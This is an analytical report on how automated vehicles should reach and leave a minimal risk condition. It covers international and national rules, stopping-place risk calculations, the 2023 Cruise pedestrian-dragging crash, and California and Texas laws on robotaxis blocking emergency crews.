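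An earlier draft of the guidance suggested that automated driving features that can hand control to a person in the vehicle would have different fallback responses from those that cannot. In April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, experts recommended leaving this explanation out because the working group had not fully explored the differences. The omission leaves a gap in the guidance, because where a vehicle stops matters more when nobody is there to move it afterwards.

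Manufacturers therefore choose the place and the manoeuvre, and must defend their choices in a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. In March 2026, the working group's Japanese co-chair explained that the rules rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring after sale than on fixed tests with pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces this explanation from the meeting's report.

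The rules' general duties limit this freedom. UN News reports that an ADS must pose no unreasonable risk and must drive at least as well as a competent human. A competent driver whose car can still steer would normally head for the shoulder. An approval authority could therefore reject a car that routinely stops in the middle lane, but it would have to rely on its own judgement because the rules do not list acceptable stopping places.

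In early December 2026, Regulation 185 is still a draft. UN News had expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but the United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft only on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations object within six months, by 30 January 2027. It would enter into force on the day it is adopted, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not begin applying it then.

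The United States is not a party to that agreement, so Regulation 185 would not bind it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* invited public comment on the draft Global Technical Regulation, including how the US position on it might relate to future domestic rules.

The guidance is further behind. The UN's working party on automated vehicles sent it to WP.29 for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If adopted, it would explain the rules GlobalAutoRegs summarises but add no obligations.

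| Text and status | What triggers the stop | Required end state | Left to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 (voluntary) | A trip that cannot or should not continue | Stopped and stable, with less risk of a crash | Everything, as it sets no requirements |
| BSI vocabulary (voluntary) | A trip that cannot continue | Stopped and stable, with less risk of a collision or other loss | Everything, as it only defines terms |
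| ISO 23793-1 (voluntary) | Not covered | An MRC, with tests only for straight and in-lane stops | Detecting failures and deciding when to begin |
| UN Regulation 157 (in force) | No response to a transition demand, or a severe failure | A standstill, in the original version inside the lane | Which faults the system treats as severe |
| EU 2022/1426 (in force) | The limits of the ODD, a disabling failure, a crash or a passenger's request | A standstill in the "safest possible place" | How the ADS decides which place is safest |
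| UN rules of June 2026 (Regulation 185 still a draft) | Situations listed in the driving requirements | A mitigated risk condition, with no place specified | The place and the manoeuvre, with a safety case |
| China's GB 44721 (from July 2027) | At level 3, nobody takes over | A minimum risk condition | The place, but the ADS must be able to change lanes |

### Complying by stopping in a dangerous place

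The main criticism of these definitions is that a manufacturer can satisfy them with a bad stop. A 2022 analysis published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society argued that SAE International's version is circular. If an MRC is whatever stopped state the ADS can reach with its present abilities, then an ADS that can only stop in its own lane always reaches its MRC.

That blurs the line between levels 3 and 4, which depends on whether the driver or the system has to reach the MRC. On the circular reading, any system that reliably stops somewhere is level 4, and nothing is left at level 3. But the classic example of level 3 is a car that stops if its driver does not respond, but cannot reliably get to the shoulder.

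SAE International avoids this result by calling a level 3 car's stop in its lane a "failure mitigation strategy". But that partly confirms the criticism, because two cars could stop in the same lane, for the same reason and with the same risk, and only the one sold as level 4 would have reached a minimal risk condition.

The Stanford analysis proposes splitting the term in two. The *attainable* MRC is the state a vehicle can actually reach, given the road, the vehicle and the limits of its ADS. The *expected* MRC is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, regardless of the ADS's limits.

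If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no ADS could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. The same is true if a blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable. But suppose a collision with a deer destroys some of the sensors, and the ADS can no longer detect whether its path to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the ADS has failed, because the expected MRC is still a stop on the shoulder, which the car could reach with a working ADS.

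This would create a minimum standard under which a vehicle that cannot continue should stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road, or a part of the vehicle other than the ADS, prevents it. A manufacturer could not lower the standard by leaving out a backup power supply. Under this analysis, some failures are inevitable and may even be acceptable, but they would still count as failures.

The proposal requires distinguishing the ADS from the rest of the vehicle, which is difficult, as acknowledged in the analysis. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. The two are even harder to separate in a robotaxi built from scratch, such as Zoox's, than in a converted car.

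The EU's phrase "safest possible place" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean the safest place that a damaged ADS can reach, or the safest place that a working one could have reached. The regulation allows for reduced braking or steering after a fault, but the rule on stopping places does not mention an ADS that has lost its sensors.

The EU's wider safety duty only partly makes up for this, because it covers the overall risk to passengers and other road users, relative to human-driven vehicles doing similar work. A fleet that drives very well could stay within the limit and still make some needlessly dangerous stops.

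### The case for leaving the place open

Regulators have a good reason not to name a single end state: the suitable response depends on the vehicle, the fault and the surroundings. In BSI's examples, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and turn on its hazard lights, while a slow shuttle with a damaged forward lidar in a city might have to halt at once.

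*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* recommends hierarchies of minimal risk conditions, so that a vehicle has different end states for different kinds of damage. If the law instead required every vehicle to reach the edge of the road, the shuttle would have to keep moving among pedestrians without its forward lidar. Requiring an immediate halt would make the car stop in fast traffic even though it could have pulled over.

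This argument is convincing against fixed end states but weaker against the Stanford proposal. The proposal would still let the shuttle halt at once, but would change how people judge the stop afterwards. If the shuttle's lidar was the only thing that kept it from stopping somewhere better, the manufacturer would have to accept that the ADS had failed to reach the expected MRC.

It could still affect behaviour indirectly. If every stop in a live lane counted against a manufacturer, engineers might program cars with damaged sensors to attempt a risky lane change. A regulator could discourage this by treating a collision or near miss during the lane change as a worse failure than a stop in the lane.

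### Unsafe stops that go unreported

Regulators can more safely leave the stopping place unspecified if they know where vehicles stop. The UN rules require manufacturers to report when an ADS fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed to reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of an April 2026 comment by SAE, the rules do not define an unsafe place, and they do not require a report when a vehicle reaches the condition in one or when conflicts occur while it is in that condition.

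Suppose one fleet has to make 1,000 such stops in a year. It reaches the shoulder 600 times, stops in a live lane 390 times and fails to reach a stable stop 10 times. Another fleet reaches the shoulder 980 times and fails 20 times. Under this duty, the second fleet's operator reports twice as many failures, although its fleet may well be safer.

Crash reports would reveal some of the worst stops. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UN rules include reporting thresholds based on what triggers a vehicle's crash recorder. Those thresholds would still exclude near misses and blocked lanes, which are likely to be far more common than crashes and could help regulators notice problems before anyone is hurt.

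The EU regulation requires more useful records. The ADS must log when it begins an MRM and when it reaches an MRC, along with the reason, the satellite position and the time to within a second. But ordinary satellite positions can be off by several metres, more than the width of a lane, so they may not show whether the car reached the shoulder. The ADS must keep a record of a completed lane change, even one that was part of an MRM, only if certain other events, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, follow within 30 seconds.

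The UN working group lists in-service monitoring and reporting as a topic for future work, so it could still close this gap. Adding a field to each report for the type of place where the vehicle stopped would help a lot.

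## Choosing where to stop

When a car cannot finish its trip, the best place to wait may be the hardest to reach. On a motorway, the shoulder is usually safer than a traffic lane, but the car may have to cross other lanes to get there, perhaps with a damaged sensor. The choice depends on both the risk of getting to each place and the risk of waiting there until somebody removes the car.

### Three types of stop

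ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) divides minimal risk manoeuvres (MRMs) into three types. In a *straight stop* (type 1), the vehicle only brakes. In an *in-lane stop* (type 2), it also steers to stay in its lane. In a *road-shoulder stop* (type 3), it leaves the traffic lanes and stops on the shoulder. BSI's *ISO/TC 204 N 4732, ISO/NP 23793-1 Intelligent transport systems* summarises the original proposal, which had five types, including a stop in an adjacent lane and one in a parking lane.

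A second part of the standard will add requirements and tests for the shoulder stop. ISO registered the project in August 2024, and *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) still describes it as a draft. The shoulder stop usually leaves the vehicle in the best place, but it is the manoeuvre that still lacks finished international tests.

According to ISO, a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) should stop the vehicle in the safest achievable way, which may not be the quickest. It may break traffic rules, for example by stopping in a lane. Ordinary collision avoidance keeps running during the maneuver. Once an MRM has begun, the automated driving system (ADS) cannot return to normal driving by itself, so a car should not start one when a brief pause would do.

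Each type of stop needs more of the car to be working than the one before. A straight stop needs only the brakes, but on a bend it can take the car out of its lane. A shoulder stop also needs steering, propulsion and sensors that cover the side and rear, and the car first has to check that the shoulder exists and is empty.

Manufacturers also have to decide which faults require a stop. In the model by Ferreira and Fallahi, a car with duplicate parts keeps driving at reduced capability after losing a sensor, a computer or a power path. It must begin a minimal risk maneuver if a steering or brake actuator fails, or if its internal network becomes too slow.

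Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, ranked faults in five "degraded states", listed in a filing with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The more capability the car had lost, the fewer options there were for where to stop. In the mildest state, the car finished its shift. In the second, it could finish its trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and then return for repair. In the third, it pulled over at the side of the road. In the fourth, a backup system slowed the car gradually while steering it out of high-risk areas such as intersections. In the fifth, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

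### Losing a capability midway

If a car loses another capability after the manoeuvre has begun, it has to change to a simpler type, for example from a shoulder stop to an in-lane stop. Changing from a simpler type to a more complex one is riskier, because a car that has already slowed down would be crossing faster traffic. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), a paper from Keio University in Japan, describes the ISO approach as a conservative sequence that prefers the shoulder at first and generally avoids changing to a more complex manoeuvre later.

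This works only if the simpler stop remains available. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, recommends that vehicles remain able to make a controlled stop throughout the fallback. It gives the example of a car that loses its main power supply in stop-and-go traffic and may run out of backup power before it reaches the side of the road.

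Suppose a car on a motorway has a backup battery that lasts 60 seconds. Braking from 100 km/h at 3 m/s² takes about 9 seconds, so the car has to give up on reaching the shoulder while the battery can still run for at least that long, plus a margin. Once the car stops, a parking brake or another device that needs no power should hold it in place. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium left open exactly when a car should give up, and asked standards bodies to develop criteria.

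### Comparing the lane with the shoulder

A simple formula puts the two kinds of risk together:

total risk = manoeuvre risk + (risk per minute once stopped × minutes until cleared)

Here risk means the chance of a serious injury, and the values are illustrative. Suppose stopping in a motorway lane has a manoeuvre risk of 10⁻⁶ (one in a million), and standing there adds 10⁻⁴ per minute. Reaching the shoulder has a manoeuvre risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but standing there adds only 10⁻⁶ per minute.

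Stopping on the shoulder adds 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ of manoeuvre risk but saves 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ for each minute stopped, so the two totals are equal after about half a minute. If a recovery crew takes 20 minutes, the total risk is about 2 × 10⁻³ in the lane and 7 × 10⁻⁵ on the shoulder, so the lane is almost 30 times as dangerous.

The answer changes with the road, the weather and the car's condition.

| Situation | Manoeuvre risk (lane, shoulder or kerb) | Risk per minute (lane, shoulder or kerb) | Leaving the lane is safer after |
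|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, clear weather | 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ | 30 seconds |
| Motorway, fog | 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 seconds |
| Slow city street | 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 minutes |
| Motorway, sensors on the shoulder side dead | 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ | 50 minutes |

On a fast road, drivers have less time to avoid a stopped car and hit it harder if they fail. On the city street, a car that expects help within six minutes should stay where it is. Kröger and Brettin likewise see a strong reason to move a car out of a motorway lane and a weaker one in a city, where traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stopped vehicles.

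Fog makes changing lanes more dangerous, but in this example it makes standing in the lane more dangerous still. The result would be different if fog also blinded the car's sensors. In the last row, the car cannot see into the lane it has to cross, which makes the manoeuvre 100 times as risky, so it should stay in its lane unless it expects to be there for most of an hour.

The length of the wait is rarely known in advance, but the formula is linear in time, so an average waiting time is enough to compare the two options. The formula's assumption of constant risk per minute is cruder, because the danger in a lane is probably greatest at first, before the traffic behind has adjusted. Kröger and Brettin also warn that changes in traffic can make even a shoulder stop unsafe.

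The manoeuvre risk also has to include the chance of failing halfway. If the car has a 1% chance of getting stuck across two lanes for 20 minutes, and standing there carries a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per minute, this adds 6 × 10⁻⁵ to the risk of the shoulder option. That nearly doubles the option's total risk, but the shoulder remains far safer than the lane.

Sometimes every place a car can reach is too dangerous to stop in. Kröger and Brettin suggest that such a car should perhaps not be driving on that road at all, even if it can handle normal driving there. Road builders could also add better places to stop. *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* compares the hard shoulder with emergency refuge lanes and "safe harbours". Sometimes the best place to stop has little to do with traffic. Stanford CIS (2022) lists the front of a hospital emergency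 department as one possible stopping place.

### How software selects a manoeuvre

Published algorithms generally assess the manoeuvre more thoroughly than the wait afterwards. The Keio paper, *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), is a detailed recent example that covers a car that has lost some of its sensors on a motorway.

The software uses a list of working sensors to check whether it can still detect the lane markings and the shoulder. It then considers up to six vehicles, the nearest ones ahead and behind in the car's own lane and in the lanes on either side. For each, it calculates the *time to collision*, the distance divided by the closing speed. For vehicles ahead, it also calculates the *time headway*, the distance divided by the car's own speed. It counts a time to collision under 5 seconds, or a time headway under 2 seconds, as too short.

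If both lidar and radar fail in some direction, the software assumes the blind area contains a vehicle. If the blind area is ahead, it places a stationary object where it last detected a vehicle, or 200 metres away if it had detected none. If the blind area is behind, it assumes a vehicle is approaching at the speed limit. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, describes the same technique of filling a blind spot with obstacles so that the planner avoids it.

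The software then chooses one of seven actions: a normal or emergency version of the straight and in-lane manoeuvres, a lane change to the right or left, or waiting in the lane for a gap. The vehicle moves towards the shoulder when it can, and travels at most an extra 200 metres while waiting for a gap. The software follows fixed rules rather than minimising a single quantity. These rules prioritise hazards ahead over hazards behind because of how traffic law assigns liability.

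The Keio team tested the software in three simulated situations. In one, the car had lost its rear sensors and was travelling at 22 m/s, with another vehicle 50 metres behind at 30 m/s. A simpler strategy braked steadily at 4 m/s², which was within the European limit for an MRM, and this led to a rear-end collision after 2.75 seconds. The new software held its speed at first, braked when the vehicle ahead slowed, and stopped without a collision.

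In another test, the car had lost the sensors on its left side and was in the middle lane of three. It waited 7.5 seconds for a gap, changed lanes twice and stopped on the shoulder. In a test without the front sensors, the car stopped 1.3 metres short of an imaginary obstacle while a real vehicle was following it. According to the paper, a closer or faster vehicle might have hit the car. A designer who used the threshold formula would ask how likely the obstacle was to exist before making the car brake hard for it.

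These tests show that the rules can work, but three situations are too few to estimate how often they fail. The software also has no estimate of how long the car will stay where it stops, so it cannot make the comparison in the table above.

In *Clothoid Curve-based Emergency-Stopping Path Planning with Adaptive Potential Field for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the stopping point must be outside any restricted area and any space where an obstacle could move, and the path must be long enough for the car to brake. The planner normally treats the edge of the road as a barrier that repels the car, so it has to open a gap in that barrier before the car can leave the road.

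*Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) compared braking inside and outside the lane after a fault. Moving sideways out of the lane took less time than stopping, and it let the traffic behind close the gap sooner.

Letting a car drive further gives it more chances to find a good place to stop, but it can end up somewhere worse. *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-Assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (2021) tested cars approaching a zone where they could not drive themselves. A car that had to stop at once stopped in its lane, 161 metres before the zone. A car with no limit on the extra distance stopped only 2.3 metres before the zone if it found no free space, and there it was more likely to block the road completely. Every car reached a safe spot when roadside equipment coordinated the manoeuvres with a different type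 of message.

*Driving Through Uncertainty* (2025) argues that fixed rules handle rare situations badly, and proposes using a large language model's common sense to choose a response. Such a model might recognise an unusual scene that no rule covers. But the model would be much harder to verify than a short list of rules, which is a serious drawback in a system that takes over when something has already gone wrong.

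### The Cruise crash

All of these methods assume that the car has a roughly correct estimate of its own state. A driverless Cruise robotaxi did not have one in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, and it dragged a woman about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to reach a safer stopping place.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash. Cruise published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Exponent also relied on data from Cruise, although it checked the car's recordings frame by frame.

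At about 9:29 pm, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light at Market Street. The woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her in front of the robotaxi, and then fled.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
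|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates as her body resists the car's movement |
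| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The robotaxi tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly until they collided. Its software checked whether either would enter its path, but did not account for what would happen if they hit each other. Exponent calculated that to avoid hitting her, the robotaxi had to command the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Braking between 0.78 and 0.25 seconds before impact could have made it less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

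The decision to move again is harder to excuse. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by the location of the impact, which it estimated from the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was lying on the ground, and the relevant lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software treated a side collision as less severe and made the car pull over to the outermost lane.

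The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software rejected the spot as a stopping place and drove on, reaching 7.7 mph. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software detected her legs briefly but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

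Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so duplicate parts would not have prevented it. A remote operator could not have prevented the second movement, because the car stood still for less than a tenth of a second. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

People at Cruise also misunderstood at first what the car had done. That night, staff drafted notes for reporters that wrongly said it had stopped completely immediately after the impact. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise tried to show officials the full video, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept them from seeing it clearly, and nobody pointed out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, which had not interviewed the regulators, blamed poor leadership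 and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because it believed Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. NHTSA investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians after two reports of crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

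On 7 November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect as a risk that the car would pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise updated the collision detection software and reported that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The report does not explain how the new software decides when to stay still, or mention the map error.

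### Should a car always stop after contact?

The crash is a strong reason for a robot to stop immediately after any contact and stay there. An impact can injure someone the sensors can't detect and can damage the sensors themselves, so the software is least reliable when it has to decide whether moving is safe.

Under the formula, even a small chance that someone is trapped under the car can justify staying. Suppose the car would stand for 20 minutes, and moving would certainly injure a person trapped underneath, while staying would not. On the slow city street in the earlier table, moving to the kerb reduces the total risk by about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The car should therefore stay if the chance that someone is under it is greater than one in 50,000. After an unexplained bump in a city, the chance is surely higher than that. Moving would have reduced the risk even less for the Cruise car, because it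 was already in the outermost lane.

On a clear motorway, moving to the shoulder reduces the risk by about 2 × 10⁻³, and the threshold rises to about one in 500. If a lorry has clipped the car's mirror and the sensors have clearly recorded it, the chance that someone is underneath is far lower. The car should then pull over if it can, because stopping in the lane would expose its passengers and the people behind to a second, worse crash. Requiring every car to stay put after any contact would also leave some on level crossings or beside a burning vehicle, and cars would stop in traffic whenever their software mistook a pothole for a collision.

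Cruise's idea of matching the response to the collision was therefore reasonable, but its software chose the milder response on poor evidence. A safer design would treat any impact it could not locate confidently as a frontal collision with a person. It would also look for evidence against its first classification, such as a wheel riding over something a quarter of a second after a supposed side impact.

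For cities, the best default is probably to stop after any contact and move only when there is positive evidence that nobody is under or against the car. A camera that covers the underside could provide that evidence, or a person could check. Kröger and Brettin point out that the ISO standard requires human involvement before a vehicle resumes driving from a minimal risk condition. The standard came out after the crash, and a mid-manoeuvre pause of a twentieth of a second might not have counted as such a condition. If every stop after a contact did count, a car in the same position would have to wait for a person before moving.

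## After the stop: blocked roads, emergency crews and restarting

A car that has reached a minimal risk condition (MRC) can stay in the road for hours. Other drivers have to steer around it, and a fire engine may not fit past it. The risk falls mostly on people outside the car and lasts until a person or the car's software moves it.

### Evidence from fire engines and ambulances

In a letter of 8 July, NHTSA (2026) told developers of driverless vehicles that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. It had documented "multiple instances" of vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

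A vehicle that drives into a fire scene should have stopped earlier, while one that blocks an ambulance should have moved. Making the software quicker to stop would reduce the first error and probably increase the second.

NHTSA called the failure a "functional insufficiency", a term from the standards for vehicles that are hazardous even though nothing is broken. It also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen them. The agency called the developers to meetings by the end of the month and warned of enforcement, but the letter imposed no penalty. NHTSA added in its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, that it had begun drafting safety guidance and performance standards for automated vehicles.

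The letter supports the claim that these obstructions recur, but it gives no incident counts or mileage from which to calculate a rate. It also makes no comparison with human drivers, who get in the way of ambulances too.

Local accounts have the same weakness. San Francisco's first responders complain that driverless cars block emergency routes and delay crews, and a city supervisor wants to fine the companies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). The office of California state senator Dave Cortese describes a more specific case in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. In August 2025, a driverless vehicle became stranded near an active grass fire close to Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move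 it. Cortese was promoting a bill on the subject, so he had a reason to choose striking examples.

In the Redwood City case, an officer spent half an hour dealing with a car during a fire, but no injury was documented. The car that obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to the fatal shooting in Austin isn't proof of harm either, because the victim might have died anyway. To prove that an obstruction harmed someone, an investigator would have to know how long it held up the crew, whether another crew arrived first, and whether earlier treatment would have changed the outcome. The investigator could learn the first two from fire departments' dispatch logs but would need medical records for the third.

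The risk may matter even without proven injuries, because a small increase in many patients' risk is very hard to detect in individual cases. The formula for choosing a stopping place can include this risk. Suppose an emergency vehicle needs a particular city lane once every ten hours, a stopped car delays it by two minutes, and each minute of delay adds an average of one in 1,000 to somebody's chance of death or serious injury. Each minute the car is stopped there adds about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ to the total risk (1/600 × 2 × 1/1,000).

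That is more than the 2 × 10⁻⁶ per minute assumed earlier for collisions on a slow city street. If we count both and assume that a car at the kerb delays nobody, moving to the kerb is worthwhile after just under two minutes instead of six. These inputs are invented, but they show that a manufacturer who counts only crashes could choose the wrong place to stop.

### California's penalties for blocking the road

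California has gone furthest in attaching legal consequences to waiting. *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) describes Assembly Bill 1777, which lets police cite the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Since 1 July 2026, manufacturers have also had to keep a telephone line open for emergency officials and fit each driverless car with a two-way voice link to a remote person.

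California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires autonomous vehicle companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and lets local emergency officials send an electronic "geofencing" directive to clear an area (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Manufacturers must direct their vehicles to leave the area within two minutes of receiving the directive, according to a state senate analysis (California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)*).

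None of this guaranteed that anyone would come to a car that could not move. Writing for the League of California Cities, Conklin (2026) argued in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that local emergency staff could be left to deal with the car because the law did not require companies to help at the scene.

SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), it requires manufacturers of autonomous vehicles to send a local technician immediately after a crash or other incident, or when an emergency official asks for one. If a fleet-wide failure may create a traffic hazard or impede emergency crews, the manufacturer must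 tell the affected cities where its vehicles are.

A violation of California's SB 1246 isn't a crime, but a city attorney or county counsel can sue, and the court can impose "specified civil penalties" that go to the city or county that sued. Senator Dave Cortese says the penalties apply when a vehicle blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes during an emergency, and Moon's *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (2026) reports the same threshold. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $10,000. The June version of the bill set penalties of up to $5,000 or $10,000 per violation, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026).

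Because the threshold is 30 minutes, a car could block an ambulance for 25 minutes without triggering this penalty, though the police could still cite its manufacturer for a traffic violation. The maximum fine of $10,000 is also small compared with the potential harm. With the invented figure of one in 1,000 per minute, a 30-minute delay adds about 3 percentage points to somebody's chance of death or serious injury. If society values avoiding that harm at $10 million, the expected loss is $300,000, or 30 times the maximum fine. A company's permit to operate is worth far more to it than $10,000, so the DMV's power over permits probably matters more than the fines.

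Lawmakers also relaxed the deadline for technicians. An early version of the bill required a technician to arrive within 10 minutes. Lawmakers changed this to 20 minutes, at least 90% of the time, according to another California Legislature analysis. The final law instead requires the DMV to adopt, by July 2028, guidelines on reasonable response times.

The June version required any outside contractor to employ at least 50 technicians. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance called this seemingly arbitrary, because a small towing company nearby might clear the road faster. The committee also worried that a broad definition of a fleetwide emergency would flood dispatchers with notices about minor incidents. The Reason Foundation, a think tank, objected to the whole approach of the April draft in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*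 (2026). It called the draft's rules rigid and prescriptive and preferred standards based on performance. That is a fair criticism of a rule on how many people a contractor employs, but a limit on how long a car may block a fire engine is itself a performance standard.

The law's reporting requirement may prove more useful than its fines. Manufacturers will have to send the DMV quarterly data on obstructions, immobilised vehicles and technicians' response times, and the DMV will publish summaries. This would supply some of the counts missing from NHTSA's letter, but the data will start in 2028 and come only from the companies.

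### Texas and the UN

Texas is relying more on conditions that a company must meet in advance. Its 2026 regulations require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, after robotaxis blocked first responders (EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026)). Unlike a fine, which comes after an obstruction, a plan can prevent the first one. But a regulator can't easily tell from a written plan whether anyone will answer the phone during an emergency.

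The UN's new driving rules also cover disruption to traffic, which has been difficult to define. A car joining a motorway disrupts traffic slightly if someone behind has to slow down. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a British proposal of April 2026 to clarify the draft guidance on "unreasonable disruption". Under the proposal, using slip roads, slowing for traffic lights and waiting at a turn without its own signal would be acceptable, even though other road users have to adapt their speed. The summary gives no length of time after which a stop becomes unreasonable, so manufacturers and approval authorities would have to judge each case.

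Another British proposal covers instructions from police and other "road safety agents". It says an automated driving system (ADS) should have a strategy to detect and respond to instructions that include "move out of way", pulling over, giving way and stopping after a collision. An officer might give these instructions by siren, loudspeaker, written sign or light bar. The manufacturer may meet the requirement without the ADS understanding the officer, for example by using a remote operator or letting the officer drive. Those options are better for a car that has stopped because its software can't handle the situation, since the same software would otherwise have to interpret the officer.

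### Could the rules make a car move too soon?

Any penalty for waiting gives a company a reason to make its cars move. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco was moving to get out of the way when it dragged a woman.

California's 30-minute threshold is unlikely to cause that kind of error, because it leaves ample time to check under a car and does not affect what the software does in the first seconds after an impact. The two-minute limit for leaving a closed area is riskier, because a car with a damaged sensor might have to drive past firefighters it cannot reliably detect to get out in time. A sensible version of this limit would excuse a vehicle that cannot move safely, as long as its operator reports where it is.

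A car should sometimes accept more risk to clear the road. Suppose an ambulance is stuck behind it with a patient whose chance of survival falls by one percentage point a minute, and a technician is ten minutes away. Waiting for the technician lowers the patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. If moving would certainly kill anyone trapped under the car, the car should still move unless the chance that someone is there exceeds about 10%. Without the ambulance, the threshold on a city street was one in 50,000. A fine based only on time cannot reflect this difference, because it is the same whether the patient has a broken wrist or has stopped breathing.

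The crew standing beside the car can also look underneath it, which its sensors may not be able to do. The California law lets officials act on what they see. For commercial vehicles without manual controls, a remote worker must be able to put the vehicle in neutral so that an official can move it, make it move as the official directs, or switch it off and keep it in place until the official gives further directions. The last option matters as much as the others, because a car that sets off by itself while paramedics are kneeling in front of it is worse than one that blocks the lane.

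Companies also face penalties for driving on when they should have stopped. In November 2026 the California DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The ban came after the robotaxis drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Losing access to every freeway in the state surely costs more than a $10,000 fine, so California's penalties do not obviously favour moving overall.

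### Why the car stopped

Clearing the road and resuming the trip are different decisions. Kröger and Brettin found that regulations and standards describe in some detail how a car should reach an MRC, but include little about how it should leave one. Their analysis begins with the cause of the stop, since a car can continue after a cloudburst ends but not with a failed computer.

The 27 listed causes fall into three groups. The largest covers problems within the car's operational design domain (ODD), such as a crash, a hardware or software fault, a lost radio connection, flash ice, a patch of fog or an object on the road. The second covers the limits of the ODD, for example when the car leaves it and the driver does not take over. The third covers causes that the designers overlooked or underestimated, including misbehaviour by passengers.

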